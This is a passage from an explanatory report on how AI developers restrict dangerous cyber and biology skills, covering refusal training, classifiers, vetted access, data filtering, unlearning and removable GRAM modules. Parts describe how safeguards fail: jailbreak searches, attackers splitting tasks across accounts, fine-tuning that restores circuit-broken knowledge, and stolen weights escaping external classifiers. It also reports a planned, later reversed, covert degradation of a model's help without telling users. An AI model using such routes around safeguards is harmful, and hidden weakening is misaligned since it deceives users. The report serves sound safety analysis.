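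The results also suggest a limit on what data unlearning could achieve. If Anthropic had trained Opus 5 on cyber tasks, even exact unlearning would only have returned it to a model never trained on them. The actual Opus 5 is roughly that model, and it still wrote a working Firefox exploit in more than half its attempts. To reduce the skill further, a developer would have to remove some of the general knowledge and programming ability behind it, or suppress the skill without removing them.

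Anthropic also gave Opus 5 default cyber safeguards resembling those on its most capable public model, because Opus 5 approached Mythos 5 on some tests. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 fall outside the five grades of evidence for unlearning because Anthropic said it left out training tasks, which is not unlearning, and did not deny using unlearning.

### One model, two products

In June 2026, between those two Opus releases, Anthropic took a different approach with its most capable model, selling it to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to a small group of vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair states that they have "the same underlying model weights". The difference is in the classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests. When the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the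 user receives a notice.

Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so unlearning can't explain any difference between them. In effect, Anthropic has disclosed that it didn't use unlearning to separate the two models, though it doesn't put it in those terms.

A company in Anthropic's position has good reasons to prefer safeguards it can turn on or off without changing the weights. It wants to sell the cyber skill as well as restrict it, and Anthropic advertised Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. If Anthropic had unlearned the skill for the public version, it would have had to train, test and serve a second set of weights. It would have needed another set for the selected biologists it planned to give Fable 5 with the biology safeguards lifted and the cyber safeguards still on. Classifiers avoid the need for these extra sets of weights, much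 as adapters do for Nova.

Classifiers are also easier to adjust than unlearning. Anthropic said it had set Fable's classifiers cautiously, so they would block some harmless requests, and it planned to narrow them after launch. For Opus 5, it allowed searches for flaws in source code, which Fable's classifiers blocked, and expected the looser settings to make the classifiers intervene about 85% less often. Vetted security professionals could get a version with even fewer restrictions. With unlearning, each of these changes might have required more training and a new round of tests.

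Safeguards also have a much larger measured effect than training. On CyberGym, they cut Opus 4.8's success rate from 78.8% to 1.0%, and Opus 4.7's from 73.1% to 7.1%. Opus 4.7 scored only one percentage point below Opus 4.6 after whatever Anthropic did in training.

But a benchmark doesn't test whether a determined attacker could get around the safeguards. Anthropic's outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across many requests, and found none, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. The classifiers also protect only the service that Anthropic runs. Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would have a model with the full cyber skills of Mythos 5. The weights would be less useful to steal if the model had truly lost those skills.

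Omitting cyber tasks from training serves a second purpose, because flagged requests fall back to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic did not train on those tasks. CyberScoop pointed out that Opus 4.8 would still give users impressive help with work that could be used for attack or defence. However, Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, which block exploit development by default.

### A hidden limit on AI research

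Fable 5 launched with one restriction that was closer to Amazon's adapters than to a simple block. Anthropic limited the model's help with tasks such as designing large training systems because it worried about speeding up other developers' work on powerful AI. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the original system card listed three kinds of method Anthropic could use: altering the user's prompt, adding steering vectors (directions that shift a model's activations as it runs), or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights and includes LoRA adapters like those for Nova. Anthropic would not tell users that it had made the model less effective.

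After strong criticism, Anthropic replaced this restriction with a visible fallback to an Opus model. The system card records the change on 11 June, two days after Anthropic published the card. The original restriction is the clearest sign that Anthropic was prepared to weaken a skill inside a model it was serving. It would still have been suppression, since it applied only to certain requests and left the skill available for others. The restriction belongs with the unnamed reductions because the system card introduces its list of methods with "such as", which leaves unclear which of them Anthropic used.

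### Later releases

Anthropic described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released, with Mythos 5.1 well ahead of Opus 5 on almost every test. These results provide no evidence of unlearning.

According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 was the first Opus model to launch with safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's in cybersecurity and biology, because more powerful models need stricter protection against misuse. These safeguards are external to the model and compatible with any approach to training, so they aren't grounds for giving Opus 5.5 a grade for unlearning either.

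## OpenAI and other developers: refusals, classifiers and restricted access

OpenAI also relies on safeguards that leave a model's skills in place, and it used them to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Two days before the release, OpenAI rated the model's cyber capability as Critical, the highest level in its risk framework, in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model reaches that level if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

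OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of the first ability on a widely used web browser. Experts supervised the model for safety but could not offer it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit for a version of the browser that lacked some of its normal defences, and after another 12 hours it had one for the official release. If OpenAI tried to remove cyber skills from Astra's weights, substantial skills remained.

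OpenAI does not report any such attempt in the announcement. It lists trained refusals, classifiers, and detection of abuse after the fact, and it reserves advanced cyber work for vetted users. Other developers combine safeguards similarly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy "defence-in-depth", meaning that if one safeguard fails, another may still stop the harm.

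### How refusal training works

Recipes differ between developers, but refusal training usually goes through these steps:

1. The developer writes a policy on what the model should refuse. A request for working ransomware would fall on one side of the line, and a question about how ransomware spreads on the other. Between them lie dual-use requests, which could serve an attacker or a defender.
2. Engineers collect example requests of every kind, including harmless ones that sound dangerous. For biology, OpenAI used real conversations, invented ones and mixtures of the two.
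3. People or another model write a preferred answer to each request. For a harmful request this is a refusal or a limited, safe reply, and for a harmless one it is a full answer. The model then trains on these answers.
4. Preference training, for instance with DPO, or reinforcement learning then strengthens the behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's own answers against the policy.
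5. Engineers, or models built for the purpose, write jailbreaks against the model, and the successful ones become new training examples.

Suppose that in step 4 the model writes four answers to the ransomware request. Two are refusals, which score 1, and two are compliant answers, which score 0, so the average is 0.5. A common form of reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of each answer based on its score minus the average. This difference is +0.5 for the refusals, so training makes them more probable, and −0.5 for the compliant answers, so training makes them less probable.

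Refusal training counts as suppression because the score depends only on the model's answer. A model that knows how to write ransomware and declines gets the same score of 1 as a model that does not know how and declines, so the training does not reward losing the knowledge.

Smaller disclosures from other companies fit the same description. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) from xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, describes supervised fine-tuning (step 3) followed by reinforcement learning, and gives refusal training as its example of a safeguard.

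### What Astra's refusals achieve and cost

OpenAI tested Astra's refusals with the classifiers off. The model refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On high-risk biology jailbreaks, the rate rose from 5.8% to 97.3%. Attacker models had written these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the older scores don't describe everyday use. The improvement is more convincing because half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra could not have learned that attacker's patterns.

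Stricter safeguards also block some harmless requests. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless requests, up from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and safely handled 99.8% of severe ones, up from 94.3%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards on and found a larger increase in wrongful refusals, from 1% to 4.7% of harmless requests. Astra also refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2%. Across all subjects, however, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses harmless requests less often than its predecessors did.

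Refusals are slow to revise because refusal behavior is trained into the model's weights. Adding a rule requires new examples, more training and another check that old jailbreaks still fail. OpenAI partly avoided this by training Astra with two refusal boundaries, a standard one for most people and a stricter one that also rules out most dual-use cyber requests. OpenAI can turn on the stricter boundary for individual accounts it considers risky without retraining the model.

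### Classifiers that read text and activations

OpenAI's classifiers run while Astra is answering and do not change its weights. A fast topic classifier scans conversations for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When it flags something, a slower model called a safety reasoner classifies the content using OpenAI's list of threats and blocks high-risk answers. The safety reasoner also enforces limits that Astra's training doesn't, such as restrictions on large-scale automated searches for software flaws by people without special access.

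Some of the classifiers read the model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, as well as its words. The simplest classifier of this kind computes a score

s = w·h + b.

Here h is the list of activations at some point in the model, and w is a list of the same length that the classifier learned from examples of harmful and harmless conversations. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and b is a constant. The classifier raises an alarm when the score is above a chosen threshold.

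When a classifier raises an alarm in Astra, the system pauses the answer before the user sees more of it. A separate check then decides whether the content is harmful, and the system either blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI had introduced these classifiers two months earlier for two of the models described in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

An activation classifier depends on the model processing dangerous subjects in a recognisable way. RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, would disturb the patterns that such a classifier has learned. A developer could still use both safeguards, but would have to retrain the classifier on the unlearned model, where there might be less for it to detect.

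OpenAI can probably revise the safety reasoner more quickly than the activation classifiers, which it trains and tunes separately for each model because activation patterns vary between models. OpenAI describes the safety reasoner as similar to the models in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, which judge a text against a written policy supplied with it. An engineer can change a rule for that kind of classifier by editing the policy. However, OpenAI also calls Astra's safety reasoner "specially trained", so some changes may still need training.

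Classifiers also block legitimate work. OpenAI said that the safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models, and it gave users who were blocked by mistake an easy way to retry on a less capable model. It predicted that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. Astra also has a monitor for unauthorised actions by the model itself, such as deleting data without being asked. OpenAI warned that these checks together could interrupt legitimate tasks, including long ones with no obvious link to security.

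How much a classifier adds to refusals depends on whether the two fail on the same prompts. Astra's refusals missed 8.5% of the cyber jailbreaks. If a classifier missed 10% of harmful answers and its failures were independent of the refusals' failures, 0.85% of the jailbreaks would get past both. If both failed on the same prompts, all 8.5% could get through. OpenAI gives this as its reason for training Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

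OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added defences against them. Four outside firms could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, but they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. To meet those criteria, a jailbreak must unlock forbidden help and leave the model capable enough for that help to be useful.

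### Catching abuse later and opening access to defenders

An attacker can split a task into steps that each look innocent and spread them over several conversations or accounts, so refusals and classifiers may not block any of them. OpenAI therefore also looks for patterns over time, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits. It can respond by watching an account more closely, moving it to stricter settings, inviting its owner to apply for vetted access, or banning it.

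This safeguard acts on the customer rather than the model, and OpenAI can apply it to one account without affecting others. It can come after the user has already received harmful help. OpenAI concedes that it is a "coarse tool", because defenders' work can look like an attack. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one user without affecting the rest.

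Vetted defenders can get broader access through the Daybreak programme. OpenAI began with a small group of testers and planned to add more. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with ordinary safeguards completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, the setting for defenders, it completed 92%. For cyber red-teaming (authorised attacks that test a system's defences), the completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

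These figures are the strongest evidence that Astra's safeguards suppress cyber skills without removing them. OpenAI describes vetted access as a more permissive configuration, and changing the configuration could not restore a skill that the weights lacked. Some limits remain even for defenders, as Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of requests on a separate test covering a wide range of cyber requests.

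As with Anthropic's Fable 5, a thief who copied Astra's weights would get its full cyber capabilities without the safeguards that operate outside the model. OpenAI encrypts the stored weights and restricts access to them.

Google has also given defenders special access. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the company offered its new model first to a select group of trusted security users through Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. The program serves organisations such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies, and its partners also get exclusive access to "Gemini for cyber" models. Google's evidence is harder to interpret than OpenAI's because a specialised model could have different weights from the public one, in which case its skills would not show what the public model contains.

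### Searching the developers' documents

Anyone can check whether a developer mentions unlearning by searching its documents for the stems "unlearn", "forget", "remov" and "filter". The table gives the results for recent documents. Where the last column refers to part of a document, the result covers only that part.

| Developer | Document and date | Measures named | Unlearning mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
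| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra system card, September 2026 | Trained refusals, classifiers, account enforcement, vetted access, filtering of personal information | Not in the sections on training data and misuse safeguards |
| OpenAI | *Path to Astra*, September 2026 | Trained refusals, classifiers, abuse detection, vetted access | No |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon safety report, October 2026 | Model training, safeguards during use, account enforcement, trusted access | Not in the headings of the chapter on mitigations |
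| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash model card, August 2026 | Safeguards against cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, without details | No |
| Meta | Announcement of safety work on Muse Spark, April 2026 | Changes to how models reason about safety | Not in the opening summary |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 model card, April 2026 | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, refusal training | Not in the summary of release safeguards |
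| Amazon | AWS's technical post on Nova, after the October 2025 launch | Adapters that reduce refusals, matching output moderation | Yes |

Amazon is the only company in the table with a named use of unlearning. The other entries record no mention of it, so they have no evidence grade. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter summary published with Astra, also contains none of the four stems.

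Searching a single Google model card for a term can give a misleading result. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) doesn't contain the word "filter", but for data processing it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash, the model that 3.7 Flash builds on. The missing word is therefore no evidence that Google left the training data unfiltered. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), for an earlier model in the family, describes filtering for duplicates, low quality and harmful content. Readers can find the whole series through Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's dated index.

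Headings and summaries can also leave the method unclear. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section called "Model Training" in its chapter on mitigations, which could cover refusal training, unlearning or both. xAI introduces refusal training with "such as", so there may be other safeguards. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) refers to advances in how Meta's models reason about safety "from the ground up", which suggests trained behaviour but doesn't specify a technique.

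A search for the four stems can also miss relevant passages, such as Anthropic's remark that it tried to "differentially reduce" the cyber skills of Claude Opus 4.7. The stem "remov" also returns irrelevant sentences, such as OpenAI's assurance that vetted access does not remove monitoring, so the passages a search finds still have to be read.

The purpose of a safety document also affects what it includes. Meta concludes in the abstract of its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* that the remaining risks are acceptable for the model's "deployment within Meta AI", the company's own assistant. That judgement covers the product with all its safeguards, so Meta could reach it whether or not the weights contained dangerous knowledge, as long as the system as a whole kept that knowledge from users.

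Most of these safeguards are not included when a developer releases a model's weights. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models and also offers ShieldGemma, a family of safety classifiers, but whoever runs Gemma can leave ShieldGemma out. Google also cannot ban the accounts of people who run their own copies or turn on stricter settings for them. Refusal training does come with the weights, but as with Amazon's Ergo, people who download them can try to undo it. Open-weight developers therefore have the strongest reason to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, by filtering or by unlearning.

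### Training summaries under the EU AI Act

A European law now forces developers to disclose something about training whether they want to or not. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, on a form designed by the European Commission. The form has three parts:

- General information covers the provider, the model, any earlier model it modifies, its release date, and the types and approximate amounts of training data.
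- The list of data sources covers public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, material collected from websites, user data and synthetic data.
- The part on data processing asks how the provider respected copyright holders' opt-outs and what it did to keep illegal content out of the training data or remove it.

The form's question about illegal content is the one closest to unlearning. In the summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking as ways of removing illegal content from the training corpus. Its answer includes nothing about changes to the weights after training, and the form did not require this information.

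A developer could fill in the form truthfully without revealing that it had made a model unlearn something. Suppose it used RMU with biology papers as the forget set and Wikipedia articles as the retain set. It would list both as data sources, but they would look the same as ordinary training data, because the form has a field for where data came from but none for whether training made a text more or less probable. If the papers were already listed because the model had first learned from them, the list would not change.

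The rules on updating summaries make unlearning even less likely to be detected. Providers must update a summary when they train a model further on additional data, but an unlearning run that reuses old data arguably adds none. One summary can also cover many models. Google's (2026) form for Gemini 3 Pro lists the models based on it, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came out about six months later, and refers readers to the individual model cards for details. Google's (2026) form for Gemma 4 likewise covers five versions. If Google unlearned something from one model in a family, the shared summary could stay the same, and only that model's card might mention it.

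Voluntary disclosure leaves larger gaps. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores companies on what they publish about their models. The index's *Google Transparency Report*, from its December 2025 edition, gives Google 0 for disclosure of how it acquired its training data and 0 on a question about the five largest sources of data from its own products and services that it used to build the model.

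If a company doesn't disclose which of its services supplied training data, users who want their data removed cannot tell whether a model learned from their messages or documents. They also have no way to check the company's claim that the model has unlearned that data.

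## Filtering training data and building removable modules

Developers who report keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model's weights say they filter the data before training. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. It reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material from GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

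Filtering has been used in production, since OpenAI filtered the training data for GPT-4o and served that model to ChatGPT's users. In GPT-4o's system card, OpenAI listed CBRN material among the content it filtered out, but described filtering as an additional layer of defence because it cannot address harms that depend on context. For example, an explanation of how a toxin works can help a doctor treat a patient or help someone poison another person.

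Filtering is much better documented in research than in products. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note that several leading developers mention filtering for harmful content, but none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it measured the effect. The researchers built their own filter and published its design.

### How a filter works

O'Brien and colleagues work at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They wanted to remove the biology that Li and colleagues' hazardous-knowledge questions test. Their filter has four steps:

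1. Keyword screen. A language model drew up a list of 6,178 terms from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology. A program searched every training document for these terms and approved any document with fewer than two of them, which was over 90% of the total.
2. Classifier. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and scored each one between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to be hazardous.
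3. Threshold. The researchers chose a score above which a document would count as hazardous.
4. Removal. The program deleted the documents above the threshold. To make up the lost volume, the researchers trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice, so that filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount.

The keyword screen uses so little computation that even the most thorough version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

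The threshold is hard to choose. Suppose a dataset has a million documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous. A keyword screen catches 980 of those, along with 79,000 harmless documents that use the same terms. It misses the other 20 hazardous documents, so no threshold can catch them. A threshold of 0.5 would catch 700 hazardous and 2,000 harmless documents, while a threshold of 0.01 would catch 950 hazardous and 30,000 harmless ones.

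| Setting (assumed figures) | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents lost |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Threshold of 0.01 | 50 | 30,000 |
| No classifier: delete everything the keyword screen catches | 20 | 79,000 |

Lowering the classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 removes 250 more hazardous documents and 28,000 more harmless ones, or 112 harmless documents for each hazardous one. Dropping the classifier removes only 30 more hazardous documents, along with over 1,600 harmless ones for each.

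O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter. They set the classifier's main threshold at 0.0105, and in some versions they skipped the classifier and deleted every document the keyword screen caught, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. With the classifier at a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94%. In one test the keyword screen found 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Its list includes terms such as "coronaviruses", "memory b cells" and "microcephaly", so the harmless documents it removes are mainly about ordinary medicine and biology.

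### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Anthropic has tested a similar filter for CBRN weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of classifier. The researchers scored five of them on harmful and harmless documents that language models had written for the purpose, leaving out only a simple search for listed names. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written policy, but running it on a whole training dataset would have cost too much. The researchers instead used a much smaller model they had trained on labelled examples, which did almost as well.

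They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents. At the threshold they selected, accuracy on Li and colleagues' questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy (2.9 of 8.7 percentage points). Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

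The unfiltered model already scored close to chance, so the experiment is weak evidence about frontier models, which have far more hazardous knowledge to lose. When the researchers added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check on the small model's decisions, the filter slightly raised the score on hazardous questions. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the invented ones on which Sonnet had done best.

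It is not public whether any Claude model on sale was trained on data with CBRN material filtered out in this way. Chen and colleagues do not name any deployed Claude model trained on such data. O'Brien and colleagues list the Claude Opus 4 system card among documents that mention filtering for harmful content, but that could be a different filter. In 2026, Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* described the CBRN experiment as earlier work and listed refusal training and classifiers as the company's current safeguards.

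### Whether the knowledge stays out

O'Brien and colleagues ran a larger experiment and also tested whether an attacker could put the missing knowledge back. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on 550 billion tokens each.

O'Brien and colleagues first had to fix Li and colleagues' test of 1,273 biology questions. Three other language models could answer 405 of the questions correctly from the answer choices alone, and always picking the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 questions from their multiple-choice test. They also ran a version that hides the choices from the model and measures which answer it gives the highest probability. Guessing scores about 25% on both versions.

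| Filter | Hazardous biology, choices shown | Hazardous biology, choices hidden | General knowledge | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Keyword screen only | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Keyword screen, with the classifier added for the last stage of training | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |

The filtered models did no better, or barely better, than guessing when the choices were hidden, but they still scored well above 25% when the choices were shown. This may mean they still had some of the knowledge or the test still contained some shortcuts. Their general scores hardly changed.

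To simulate an attacker who had downloaded the weights, the researchers then trained the models further on about 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers. The papers came from the collection that Li and colleagues had built alongside their questions. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models had learned some of the material but still scored below the original unfiltered model.

For comparison, they applied circuit breaking, a relative of RMU, to an unfiltered model. Circuit breaking trains adapters that scramble a model's activations on harmful text, and before the attack it worked about as well as filtering. But the knowledge was still in the weights, and scores rose sharply again after a little further training. This happened even when the model was trained on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a customer adapting the model could undo the safeguard by accident. The same articles did not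 restore the filtered models' knowledge.

The filtered models resist attack but are not immune to it. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a determined group could use much more computing time. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same work, says the researchers do not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data, but hope it will stop attackers who have little such data.

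Filtering also fails when the attacker supplies the knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a Claude model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one. A chatbot that can search the web could therefore recover much of what its developer filtered out, if it is online.

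Circuit breaking worked better against this attack because it disrupts the processing of harmful text wherever the text comes from. Models with both safeguards resisted more kinds of attack than models with only one. None of the models withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and put the abstract in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could use this weakness to control access, by serving a filtered model to everyone and connecting it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users.

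In earlier studies, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on precise facts, because a model can learn them only from a small share of documents. A tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on particular facts, so a model can pick it up from almost any text.

### Filtering single tokens

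Deleting whole documents discards useful text when only a sentence is hazardous, and it misses hazardous fragments in documents that otherwise look harmless. Models can learn a lot from fragments. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 was trained on English web pages but picked up some basic French from the occasional phrases quoted in them.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. A newspaper report on a flood, for example, would lose only a sentence on treating cholera. They tried two versions of the method. In one, the model reads the unwanted tokens but isn't trained to predict them. The other also replaces these tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

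The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous skills, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in, while keeping knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced knowledge of biology less than document filtering did.

The advantage grew with model size. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, the token-filtered models scored close to chance.

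Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU by measuring how much medical text an attacker needed to bring each 1.8-billion-parameter model back to the level of the unfiltered one. The attacker needed 13 times as much text for the model with placeholders as for the RMU model, but only 1.5 times as much for the document-filtered model. Document filtering's lead over unlearning was therefore much smaller here than its lead over circuit breaking in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, although the subjects, models and attacks all differed.

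One worry about filtering is that a model may need to know a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer others. The model with placeholders refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused other questions almost as often as health questions.

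By deliberately mislabelling some tokens, the researchers found that even a small rise in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text, but that removes more useful text and weakens the model in general. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

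### GRAM: knowledge in removable modules

Filtering produces a model with a fixed set of knowledge, so a company that wanted to offer advanced virology only to vetted laboratories would have to train two models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues propose a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) to produce both versions from a single training run. Most of them work at AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, and two work at Anthropic.

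Each layer of a language model contains a block of artificial neurons, small units that transform the layer's activations. GRAM adds a few extra neurons to every such block for each sensitive subject. The extra neurons for one subject form its module. With four subjects, the output of a block is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + m₃E₃(h_in) + m₄E₄(h_in) + m₅E₅(h_in).

Here h_in is the list of activations that enters the block, and E₁ is the contribution of the general neurons, which are always on. E₂ to E₅ are the contributions of the four modules. Each m is 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off, so switching a module off has the same effect as deleting its neurons.

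Before training, someone has to label the text by subject. The training program then treats general and sensitive text differently:

- On general text, the model trains in the usual way. For some batches the program also switches on one module at random, so that the model learns to work whether or not modules are present.
- On virology text, the general weights and the virology module predict the next word together. The program always updates the virology module afterwards, but freezes the general weights for some of the batches.

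Because the module gets more of the training on virology, most of the specialised knowledge collects there. The separation is deliberately incomplete, and in the main experiment about half of the batches of sensitive text also updated the general weights. More of these updates make the model better at the subject when the module is on, but they also leave more knowledge of the subject in the model after the module is removed.

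### How GRAM compares with filtering and unlearning

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised software. The general text came to 16 billion tokens, and each subject had about 40 million. Each of the four modules can be on or off, which gives 16 configurations. Roland and colleagues compared five of these, the four with one module on and the one with none, to five models that they had trained separately on filtered data.

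Each model's ability to predict text on a subject was expressed as a compute ratio. The ratio is how far through its training an ordinary model, trained on all the data, reached the same level. A ratio of 1 means the tested model matches the finished ordinary model, and a ratio of 0.6 means it matches the ordinary model 60% of the way through training.

An earlier trial tested removal on children's stories with a much smaller model, using the same scale. With the module for a topic on, GRAM averaged 0.95 and filtering averaged 0.96. When the forgotten topic was stories about deadlines, GRAM fell to 0.61 and filtering to 0.65. Both scores stayed well above zero because predicting a story about a deadline mostly requires knowledge of ordinary English.

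On the four real subjects, GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, using a fifth of the training computation. Roland and colleagues also tried an unlearning method called MaxEnt on a finished model. MaxEnt trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over many possible next words when it reads a forget text. It appeared to work at first, but after the researchers trained each model on about half a million tokens from the forgotten subjects, the MaxEnt model recovered most of what it had lost. GRAM and the filtered models resisted relearning about equally well.

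That attack used about one six-hundredth as much text as O'Brien and colleagues did, and Roland and colleagues describe it as a model of a limited adversary. It shows that GRAM is sturdier than MaxEnt, but not how GRAM would fare against someone with a large library of virology papers.

GRAM has a clearer advantage over filtering when many documents lack labels. In one test, the researchers hid half of the labels. The filter let the unlabelled documents through as general text, so models trained on the filtered data learned the forbidden subjects and reached a ratio of 0.85 on them. The GRAM models trained on unlabelled text with every module on, and their ratio fell to 0.60 once the modules were turned off. Roland and colleagues think that a module that has begun to specialise in virology also absorbs most of the learning from unlabelled virology text, but they have not confirmed this.

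A simpler design did almost as well as GRAM in the main tests. It starts with a filtered model and trains a LoRA adapter for each sensitive subject. This resembles Amazon's arrangement for Nova, except that these adapters supply missing knowledge instead of loosening refusals. When the researchers switched on all four subjects at once, the adapters interfered with one another, while GRAM's modules worked together without loss.

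Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping only virology. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size. On the removed subjects, both fell further behind the ordinary model as size increased, but larger GRAM and filtered models still did better than smaller ones. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and one result at 5 billion parameters did not fit the trend.

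Predicting text is also a limited test of a dangerous skill. The cybersecurity module learned from academic papers, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted more of them. A model could get worse at that and still write exploits, since Claude Opus 5 developed considerable skill at writing them without training on cyber tasks. Roland and colleagues accept that some abilities may be too entangled with useful ones for any method to separate. They also do not know whether the separation would survive the later stages of training, which turn a raw model into a chatbot.

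### Whether anyone serves a GRAM model

In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that GRAM "has not been applied to any of the production models at Anthropic" and that it was "not sure it ever will be". Roland and colleagues repeated the first point in a post dated 8 July 2026. These statements are unusually direct, though they cannot cover models that Anthropic released later. The company may still be interested in the method. About three weeks after the announcement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, named the research as one of the promising ways to make open-weight models safer, according to AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*. A developer could delete the sensitive modules before releasing the weights, so people who downloaded the model would never have them.

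GRAM falls between filtering and unlearning. Deleting a module from a trained model fits the working definition of unlearning. But like SISA, which splits training data into portions, GRAM works only if the developer plans for it before training. It belongs in the research-only grade based on the evidence so far, including Anthropic's statement of non-use.

### When filtering comes too late

Filtering cannot change a trained model. If OpenAI discovered that its filter had missed a thousand dangerous papers, it could correct the filter for its next model, but the copies of gpt-oss already downloaded would not change. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1% to the cost of training, but fixing a finished model with an improved filter would mean paying for the whole training run again.

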